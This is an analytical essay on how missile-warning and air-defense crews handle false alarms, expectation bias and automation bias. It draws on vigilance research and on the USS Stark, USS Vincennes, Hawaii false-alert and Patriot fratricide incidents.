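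The closest match to missile warning comes from a control center for high-altitude traffic in West Africa. Over 11 months its system produced 315 conflict alerts, and experts judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Controllers may also start to disregard a system's other warnings if these use the same sound as its frequent false alerts, a danger that the paper raises but the American study did not test. For the same reason, a command post should not use one tone for both a routine sensor test and a possible attack.

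Hospital alarms are often false, and staff often cannot see what they are about. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital and judged 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked to be false. These counts do not measure how staff respond, but *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), the journal version of the controllers' study, reports that false alarms do cause cry-wolf behavior in health care. A nurse has to leave one patient to check another's alarm, while a controller need only look at the screen.

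A missile-warning crew resembles the controller in some ways and the nurse in others. SAC's duty officers could quickly check a warning against their direct sensor data, while an officer who sees only a processed count has to telephone someone. If the controllers' advantage was that they could see the traffic themselves, then giving every crew direct sensor data, and practice watching it before any alarm sounds, should protect against alarm fatigue better than lectures about it.

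### Fewer alarms, and alarms with a likelihood

The obvious remedy is to stop producing false alarms. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, recommended changing both the algorithms that generate controllers' alerts and the way the alerts appear. Engineers can remove the causes of some false alarms without causing more misses. The West African center had false alarms partly because its system combined aircraft positions from different sensors incorrectly. The message that set off the alarms of June 1980 was also a removable cause, and NORAD replaced it.

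Repairs like these have limits, because even a much better sensor gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) make this point about very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, and their experiments examined how people's response times change as the share of true warnings falls. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate of the sensor in the earlier worked example from 0.1% to 0.01%, the probability of an attack after one confirmation in peacetime would rise from about 0.1% to about 0.9%. The crew would benefit from having a tenth as many false alarms to deal with, but more than 99 alarms in 100 would still be false.

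Designers can also make alarms show how likely they are to be true. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), participants did a tracking task while a computer monitored a second display and indicated, by color or by voice, how likely that display was to contain a signal. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload. This result is encouraging, but signals in such an experiment are common enough for people to learn what each grade means.

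For missile warning, the grade should describe only the strength of the sensor's evidence, leaving the starting odds to the commander. Suppose the sensor from the worked example sorted its alarms into two grades:

| Alarm | Share of attacks | Share of non-attacks | Chance of attack, peacetime odds | Chance of attack, crisis odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 86% |
| Weak | 35% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 28% |
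| Ungraded | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 49% |

A strong alarm is about 15 times as good evidence of an attack as a weak one, whatever the state of the world, so grading alarms lets a crew put its effort where it is most useful. But nine in ten false alarms would be weak, so crews would learn to disregard weak alarms first, even though over a third of real attacks would begin with one. A graded system therefore needs a minimum check for every weak alarm, and drills in which a weak alarm turns out to be the start of an attack.

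### Shorter watches

Mackworth's results suggest that operators should take turns at the screen. In a short history of vigilance research, Noyes lists shorter working periods and breaks among the measures Mackworth found helpful. The breaks can be short. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in vigilance.

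The European Union already applies a strict version of the rule, letting airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether the limit is necessary. In a laboratory, one group of screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and another worked for an hour without stopping. The breaks made no difference to performance. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners worked for up to 60 minutes, and their hit rate declined with time only when they had many images to inspect per minute. Buser suggests airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

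These findings probably differ from Mackworth's because screeners have a more varied task and each image stays up until they have judged it. Watching a nearly empty display is more like the clock experiment, so the case for rotating operators is stronger there. However, the operator who takes over does not know what the display showed ten minutes earlier. A crew can reduce that risk by overlapping the two operators for a minute and forbidding changes while a conference is open. Nobody has published a comparable trial with missile-warning crews, so any fixed time limit for them would be a guess.

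### Feedback on every alarm

Research on visual search suggests that when targets are rare, crews should not be told after every alarm whether they judged correctly. Feedback did help Mackworth's participants, however, and RAND built its air-defense training on it.

Caruso and colleagues found that searchers who received feedback after every image raised their thresholds for reporting rare targets considerably more than those who received none. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was present, which reminds searchers how rare targets are. A duty officer who hears "correct, no attack" after each of several hundred conferences a year learns the same lesson. Nobody can withhold that feedback on the job, because officers can tell from the absence of explosions that there was no attack.

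Summaries at the end of a block of images had no reliable effect on thresholds, which would make them safer than immediate feedback. That result rests on six comparisons from one publication, but it fits with how RAND's crews discussed a whole session afterwards.

Some researchers have falsely told people that they had missed targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that this reduces misses of rare targets, as does greater motivation. But Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer, the reverse of the usual error. A warning crew trained this way might overreact to alarms. A crew that discovered the deception would also have good reason to stop believing its instructors.

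Feedback works better when it addresses how the crew checked the alarm. After a false alarm, a supervisor can tell the crew that it called the right radar site within 30 seconds but forgot to ask whether the equipment was working. That comment would be just as useful if the attack had been real, and it does not reward anyone for assuming the alarm was false.

### Test signals in live work

Airports use *threat image projection* to make threats less rare for baggage screeners. The system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added a false image. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without that image.

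The method measures screeners' skill reasonably well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 professional screeners over four years at a European airport. Screeners who found more inserted images were also more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 images per screener were enough for moderately reliable scores if the images were hard enough. However, the scores count only hits, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Some American airports also failed to report their data between 2009 and 2014, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

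Inserted images might also help screeners find real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays without raising more false alarms.

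A second experiment, in which students looked for either a T or an O, exposed a serious weakness. When all the inserted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because the inserted targets drew people's eyes toward similar shapes but did not make them examine more of the display. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and not from the feedback alone.

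Harder tasks may still produce extra false alarms. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, and the students hardly ever raised false alarms in any condition. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes research on simulated baggage in which false alarms rose when targets appeared 98% of the time. An ambiguous missile track is more like a cluttered suitcase than a letter, so a warning crew should expect some increase too.

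Having a second person read the data may help as much as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Warning crews already have several people who can look at the same data, but this helps little if the junior members wait for the senior member's opinion.

Inserting fake attacks into a live missile-warning display would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly as training. An airport machine can take a few seconds to show that a threat was fake, while only one screener and one bag wait. In June 1980, SAC gave the order to start engines after only two minutes. A test would have to last long enough for the crew to judge the evidence, but end before anyone acted on it at any command post that received the data. If the message revealing the test failed to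 arrive, the test would become a false alarm. If the message went out by mistake during a real attack, or an enemy sent it, crews would stand down when they should be reporting.

Regular tests would also give officers good reason to doubt the display. If a command inserted one simulated attack a week and a real one occurred once a century, there would be about 5,200 simulated attacks for every real one, and officers would be right to assume that any attack on their screens was a test. Airport screeners also see far more inserted bombs than real ones, but they can press the button every time because a wrong press does little harm.

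Inserting a harmless event would avoid the worst of this danger. A supervisor could have a sensor site stop sending data for a minute, while another site covered the same area, and see who noticed. That would be a fair test of attention. But if Becker's results carry over, it would do little for a crew's ability to recognize an attack, because the outage would not look like one. Signals that resemble an attack would help a crew most, but they are too dangerous to put on a live screen.

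The safest place for practice alarms is an isolated simulator just before the watch. Several of the studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who trained with frequent signals did better on later watches, whether signals there were frequent or rare. Another found that people who had practised for several hundred trials, until recognition became automatic, did not get worse over a session. Ten minutes of varied attacks, harmless launches and faults could give an operator some of that benefit without sending false missile data to another command post. The operator may then start the watch too ready to see attacks, so they should be told, just before sitting down at the live display, that attacks are much less likely there than in the simulator.

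## Training against seeing the attack one expects

Intelligence warnings, a recent loss or a fight already under way can leave an operator too ready to see an attack, just as simulator practice can, and no instructor can clear them from the operator's mind before the watch. A run of harmless contacts can instead leave the operator too ready to dismiss a real attack.

The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. In May 1987 the crew of USS Stark expected an approaching jet to fly past, but it hit the ship with two missiles. In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes expected an attack and shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard. A ship's officers can shoot, unlike a missile-warning crew, but both read displays and have a few minutes to tell a commander whether an attack is coming.

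### USS Stark, May 1987

Iraq and Iran were at war, and Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships. They had done so twice on the morning of 17 May. Briefers had told Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger, according to the formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released in redacted form.

Stark's crew had plenty of notice. At about 8:15 that evening the captain learned that an Iraqi aircraft was heading south, and told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defense in the captain's absence, to watch it closely. From 9:01 the ship's operators tracked the jet continuously on their own radar. At 9:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, but the officer said no and told the operator to wait.

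At 9:05 the jet turned toward the ship. Nobody noticed until about 9:07, when the pilot was launching the first missile. The officer then sent for the captain, ordered a warning and told an ensign to man the weapons console, but the ship's second in command, who had come in to discuss paperwork, was sitting in its chair. The first missile struck at 9:09. Thirty-seven sailors died, and Stark's crew never fired a weapon.

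The displays had been accurate throughout. The investigators found that the watch had assumed the jet would "fly benignly by" and had organized its work around collecting data for the report it would have to file afterwards. The captain and the watch officers also disagreed about the ship's state of readiness that night.

The released copy blacks out the investigators' opinions, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quoted some of them at the time. The investigators concluded that Stark's weapons, properly used, could have defended the ship before it took the first hit, and they accused the captain of "laxness". A House committee also investigated, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report* gives the Navy's inquiry more weight because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved, while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

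### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired at its helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters, and flew toward the ship. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the airliner. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported and remembered.

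| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet at launch |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Code 6760, in a mode all aircraft use | Code 1100, in a military mode, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Path | Inside its airway, 3.4 miles from the center | Veering into an attack position |

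The F-14 report has a fairly clear technical explanation. A transponder answers a ship's radio query with a code. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept receiving signals from the airfield instead of following the plane. Unusual atmospheric conditions carried signals farther than normal, so the reply he saw probably came from a military aircraft parked there. He announced a possible F-14, and nearly everyone in the room accepted it.

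The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer who called out updates at every gap on a crowded voice circuit and was yelling by the end. His own console showed the altitude rising. So did the console of the officer who advised Rogers on air threats, but that officer passed the reports on without looking at it. He later said that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to data. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

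Two Navy medical officers suggested that someone convinced an F-14 is attacking may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief, which they called *scenario fulfillment*. Fogarty adopted this as an opinion, but also offered a simpler possibility. The petty officer may have read out the plane's range, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude. Three other people also thought the plane was descending, but they may have got the idea from him. Several of the crew remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the plane's recorded altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the plane fell.

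The tapes show that the reports were wrong and that nobody corrected them. Scenario fulfillment is a plausible explanation, but it remains a conjecture because the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and nobody can test how a calmer crew would have handled those seven minutes. USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers only a rough comparison, since it was not in a gunfight and the plane was not flying toward it. Its captain watched the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat because it would not pass close to Sides, it was emitting no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless.

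Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an attacker could also climb, use an airway or send a civilian code.

Crowe was right that none of these signs rules out an attack. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed airways, and they used every kind of code. But a steady climb inside an airway on a civilian code is much more typical of an airliner. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not a threat. The plane's failure to answer radio warnings should have been treated as weak evidence of an attack, since an airline pilot busy with takeoff was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.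 American crews in the area had little experience of how airliners responded to challenges. Only two of the 150 challenges they issued in the month before went to airliners.

Crowe also wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the plane with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". The ship's system had already labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. A crew that assumes an aircraft is hostile until proved otherwise will fire whenever time runs out, because nothing on a radar screen can prove that it is harmless.

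The crew's mistaken account persisted after the incident. That evening, Vincennes reported in writing that the plane had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe told the public that it had been diving and outside its normal airway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If the crew had discussed the engagement from memory, they would have confirmed one another's mistake, so instructors should start debriefings with the recorded data.

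### Whether Stark shaped Vincennes

After the Stark incident, the Navy revised its rules of engagement. Crowe wrote that the new rules clarified commanders' authority and stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty listed the incident among the main reasons for the decision to fire on the airliner and described the thought of it as one of the human factors involved.

It is much less certain that Rogers would have held fire without Stark. Stark is not on the published list of indicators he recalled using, though one item is blacked out. He also had immediate reasons for alarm, including the gunboats, the fighters newly moved to Bandar Abbas and a warning of attacks over the 4 July weekend. He had announced that he would engage at 20 miles but waited until the plane was about 10 miles away, so he was not simply quick to shoot. The captain of Sides, who had the same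 rules and the same memory of Stark, reached the opposite conclusion.

The official response to Stark seems poorly matched to what went wrong. The rules in force in May 1987 already included the sentence, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Stark's officers had permission to defend the ship, but they didn't notice the jet's turn and didn't have people at the right consoles. Reminding captains that they may fire first lowers the threshold for shooting without helping anyone notice a turn. Practice in tracking a jet, warning it and manning the weapons early would have helped Stark's crew without making them more likely to mistake an airliner for a fighter.

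Before reaching the Gulf, the Vincennes crew trained mostly against attacks by missiles, patrol boats, strike aircraft and terrorist aircraft. In one exercise in the Philippines, they had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. Because the ship deployed early, they missed two of the usual exercises for ships bound for the Gulf. Fogarty concluded that the ship was adequately trained, but he recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers, which suggests that he saw a gap in the training.

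### Critical thinking

Fogarty and Crist both recommended studying how stress affects crews on such ships. The Navy's main research program on the subject became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which developed training and decision aids for combat information centers in the 1990s.

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, treated the Stark and Vincennes incidents as the same kind of decision going wrong in two ways. They interviewed officers about nine real encounters and used the interviews to build a four-part course. The first part taught officers to turn a suspicion into a full story of what must already have happened and what should happen next, and to compare that story with the facts. The second taught them what a story of hostile intent has to explain, such as why the enemy would choose this target and how the aircraft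 found it. The third taught them to challenge their own conclusions, and the fourth taught them to judge when there was time for any of this.

To challenge a conclusion, an officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown it to be false, although all the observations are true. The officer has to explain how that could be, then assume that this explanation is also wrong and find another.

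In one of the encounters, a slow, low aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran without answering electronic challenges. Everything except its speed suggested an attack, so the officer in charge of air defense tried to work out why an attacker would fly so slowly. If the pilot was searching by eye, he would not be flying straight. If he already knew where the ship was, he would be heading directly for it. If he was searching by radar, the ship would detect the signal. The only remaining explanation was that he meant to shoot blind, which the officer found implausible. He held fire but pointed a fire-control radar at the plane as a warning, and the pilot immediately identified it as friendly.

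The method could do more harm than good if it only makes officers better at explaining away awkward facts, because someone with that skill can defend any belief. Scenario fulfillment would look just like this to the officer experiencing it. Cohen and colleagues therefore taught officers, as a last step, to look at how many unlikely assumptions the story had come to need.

They tested the course twice:

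| | Surface Warfare Officers School | Naval Postgraduate School |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 60 | 35 |
| Comparison group | 20 of the 60 | None |
| Training | 90 minutes, by discussion | Two sessions of about two hours, with simulator practice |
| Effect on critical-thinking skills | Improvements in all, some only as trends | Significant improvements in all |

The researchers paused simulated encounters and asked officers to judge an aircraft's intent, list the evidence against that judgment, explain that evidence and suggest alternatives. The researchers asked for these things openly both before and after training, so the gains probably reflect skill and not just a better guess at what the researchers wanted. But the more impressive results came from the school with no comparison group, where officers may have improved partly through practice. Officers also wrote their answers while the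 clock was stopped. The tests therefore show that a few hours of training can teach officers to find more reasons why they might be wrong, but not that officers will use the skill in a real encounter, when they may have four minutes to decide and people are shouting.

### Team debriefings and stress

In another part of TADMUS, crews learned to correct themselves as a team. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe the final version in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. After a short lesson on teamwork, six officers ran a scenario while observers noted good and bad examples of how the officers shared information, supported one another, led and communicated. An instructor then replayed the scenario, pausing at the crucial moments, and helped the team decide what to change. After a second run, the officer playing the captain led the discussion, and the others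 had to recall specific examples of their own mistakes.

The replay addresses a failure that the crystal ball exercise does not. On the Vincennes, the aircraft's correct altitude was available at several consoles, so the crew needed someone to read it out more than they needed a better theory. The replay also lets a team compare its memory with the record.

Johnston and colleagues report that earlier TADMUS experiments had improved performance under stress. For a final test in 1999 they planned to compare eight teams that had both the training and new display software with eight that had neither. A better score for the first group could come from either the training or the software. Five other teams had used the software alone, but mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure.

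The program also developed *stress exposure training*. Trainees learn how stress affects attention, practise ways of coping, and then do their real task while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure and extra work. A 1996 review by Saunders, Driskell, Johnston and Salas covered 37 studies of a closely related method and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance, with a larger effect on anxiety. That is encouraging, but a calm officer can still hold a wrong belief. Johnston and colleagues didn't have time for stress management in their final course, so they kept decision making and teamwork instead, which was probably the right choice.

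### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

People who expect an attack can mistake a drill for one. During a drill on 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning that a ballistic missile was approaching. North Korea had tested long-range missiles the year before, and Hawaii had recently resumed tests of its attack sirens.

The US Federal Communications Commission published its staff's report that April. A night supervisor had tested the day shift without notice as it came on duty. Pretending to be US Pacific Command, the supervisor played a recording over the telephone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", from the script for a real attack. The day supervisor had heard that there would be a drill but thought it was for the outgoing shift, so nobody was properly supervising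 the people who took the call.

The worker said in a written statement that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real. His colleagues in the room understood that it was a drill. When the software prompted him to confirm the alert, he clicked yes. The prompt couldn't guard against a sincere mistake because it went to the person who had made it. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones.

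The state's own investigation found that the worker had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Tension with North Korea may have made the message easier to believe, but his record suggests a more ordinary cause. He may also have sent the alert by mistake and given his explanation afterwards. The commission said in its preliminary findings that it could not fully judge his account because it had not been able to interview him.

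The agency then required two people to approve every alert and test, required that supervisors be told of all drills in advance, and prepared a correction message. It also suspended missile drills during the investigation. The second approval would very probably have stopped this alert, since the others in the room knew it was a drill. Clear notice to supervisors would have prevented the day supervisor's misunderstanding while still allowing the drill to surprise the crew. Trainers should run surprise drills on equipment that cannot reach the public, and keep the words "this is not a drill" out of every drill.

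### What a trainer can do

Crews should say early what evidence would prove them wrong. Stark's officers might have agreed that if the jet turned toward them or came within 40 miles, they would call the captain and man the weapons console. Vincennes's officers could have agreed that an attacking F-14 should be descending, and assigned one person to read the aircraft's altitude from the console every 30 seconds. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people became less overconfident when they had to look for reasons they might be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming the evidence in advance works better than looking for it later, but it has an obvious advantage under stress, because the crew has already done the hard thinking.

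An instructor can also assign someone to argue for the harmless explanation. That person needs a fixed moment to speak and the right to demand one check, such as "read me its altitude now", because just mentioning the possibility is not enough. On Vincennes, an officer called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, and nothing else happened. On Sides, two men identified the plane as a pilgrimage flight, but the officer they told did not remember hearing them. On a ship like Stark, where everyone expects nothing to happen, the assigned person should argue for an attack. The best evidence for the technique is the crystal-ball training, but the officers learned it together with three other lessons, so its separate effect is unknown.

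Pairs of scenarios that begin alike and end differently show crews how much their expectations drive their decisions. Cohen and colleagues used a similar method. In one of their scenarios, Iranian fighters fly rapidly at the ship and most trainees hold fire. Later, an Iranian boat shoots at the ship, a similar group of fighters approaches, and most trainees engage, although the rules of engagement apply in the same way both times. Some change is reasonable, because an attack by a boat makes an air attack more likely. But an instructor can test whether the crew still checks what is approaching by running the second approach in two versions, one with fighters and one with an airliner climbing out of the same airfield.

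No published trial has compared paired scenarios with ordinary ones, so the case for them rests on Fogarty's recommendation and on what happened on the two ships. Stark and Vincennes would make a good pair because in both incidents the ship's radar picked up a single aircraft more than 40 miles away, and the first missile was launched six or seven minutes later. The captains had even less time. Rogers learned of the possible threat only about four minutes before he fired, and nobody told Stark's captain that his ship had the jet on radar. A crew that has just been through the Stark scenario will be tempted to fire in the Vincennes one, and it should experience that temptation in a simulator before it does at sea.

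## Teaching crews when to trust the computer

The Vincennes crew believed one another even though their consoles showed the right altitude. Nearly fifteen years later, during the Iraq war, crews of Patriot, an American air-defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile, and in the other it had displayed a missile that did not exist. Telling crews to trust their displays would have helped on Vincennes but done harm with Patriot. Crews therefore need to learn when the computer is likely to be wrong and how to check it in time.

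### How reliance forms

People come to rely on an automated aid mainly because of its record. An officer who has checked fifty of its answers and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one as carefully, especially with other work waiting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving an aid's accuracy can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

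Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. A *commission error* is following the computer when it is wrong, and an *omission error* is failing to act because the computer gave no alert.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how much an automated aid changes what people notice by putting 80 students in a basic flight simulator and giving half of them the aid. The students with the aid had much lower response rates than those with only their instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Students in a simulator have little at stake and little training, so the experiment can't show how a professional crew would behave.

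Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They found complacency mostly where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate it. They also wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Experience may even make omission errors more likely, since Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones.

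Instructions to be skeptical probably fail because relying on a good aid is usually the right choice. Suppose an officer working alone judges 90% of cases correctly, the aid judges 99% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases with two possible answers, the officer and the aid will disagree 108 times, and the aid will be right in 99 of those. An officer who overrules the aid out of general caution will usually be wrong and will soon learn to stop.

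Checking the aid against separate evidence is much more useful than getting a second opinion. Suppose the aid is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and the officer can look at direct sensor data, which contradict the aid in 90% of the cases where it is wrong but only one in a thousand where it is right. The data will contradict the aid about ten times, and the aid will be wrong in nine of them. The officer can then follow the aid nearly all the time and still catch most of its mistakes. But this works only if the officer looks at the sensor data even when nothing seems wrong, and a long run of correct answers weakens that habit.

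### Practising with an aid that fails

Trainees may keep that habit longer if the aid fails during practice. In a study published in 2008, Manzey and two colleagues tested this by having people run a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Trainees who had seen the aid fail during practice later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though still not completely. The people who followed a wrong recommendation tended to be those who checked least.

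Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied a different kind of failure with 24 participants. Their aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced misses, in which a fault occurred but the alarm did not sound. The rest were only told that failures might occur.

| | Effect of meeting missed alarms in training |
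|---|---|
| Complacency about the alarm | Reduced |
| Omission errors | Reduced |
| Complacency about the diagnosis | No effect found |
| Commission errors | No effect found |

The trainees seem to have learned that the alarm could fail, but not that the whole aid could. Similarly, in experiments by Becker and colleagues, extra practice with Ts did not help students find Os in a letter search. Bahner and colleagues tested only 24 people and could have missed a modest effect on commission errors, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Still, instructors should not expect practice with one kind of failure to protect against the other. A missile-warning crew needs drills in which the computer reports missiles that aren't there and others in which it misses real ones.

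These results are hard to reconcile with the review's statement that training cannot prevent automation bias, although Manzey worked on all three papers. The most likely explanation is that training can reduce the bias without fully preventing it. Experiencing failures during training made people check more, but some still checked too little. Such training is worthwhile as long as nobody assumes that a trained crew is certain to catch the computer's mistakes.

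Failure training could also make people distrust a good aid. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They found that bad experiences with the aid had stronger effects than good ones. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. An instructor who stages too many failures may therefore lead officers to dismiss a correct warning.

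The number of staged failures matters because a habit that succeeds in the drill can fail on duty. If the instructor makes the aid wrong in a fifth of the practice cases, an officer who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 260 of every 1,000 cases and be right in 180 of those. Overruling the aid is therefore usually correct in practice. If the officer keeps doing it on duty, where the aid is 99% accurate, they will disagree with the aid in 108 of every 1,000 cases and be wrong in 99 of those.

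As with simulated attacks, instructors have to stage failures of the aid far more often than they happen in service, so they should tell trainees its real failure rate and judge them on whether they checked its answer. In some drills, the aid should also give a startling answer that the sensors confirm. A trainee who checks the answer and then follows the aid has done as well as one who checks and overrules it.

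### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army learned from its Patriot missile system that crews need training on the computer's mistakes. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the trouble to the origins of the automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he reports that an engineer from the main contractor told him the mode's rules for engaging targets came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A low threshold for firing made sense there, because a missed warhead could destroy a city and few friendly aircraft fly that high. Patriot used the same rules in much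 lower airspace full of friendly aircraft.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they arrived too fast for people to control each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very confident in the system after the war. It then lowered the experience level of its crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned against this course in a 1992 working paper, without success.

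On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

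The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of query.

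The inquiry criticized the training more directly. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognizing generic threats rather than concentrating on the threats Iraq could pose or on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Reminding the crew to obey their instructions would not have saved the Tornado, because they had followed the rules of engagement, as US Central Command's investigation also concluded, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

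The missing reply to the query was weak evidence of an enemy, even though it looked like confirmation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the main identification system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30-day campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If one flight in a hundred had a faulty transponder, 410 friendly flights would have failed to answer. Crews that treated silence as proof of an enemy would then have had dozens of chances to fire on a friendly aircraft for every real missile.

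### An order with two meanings

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before the system fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, who was on a bombing run near Karbala, was killed, CBS News reported.

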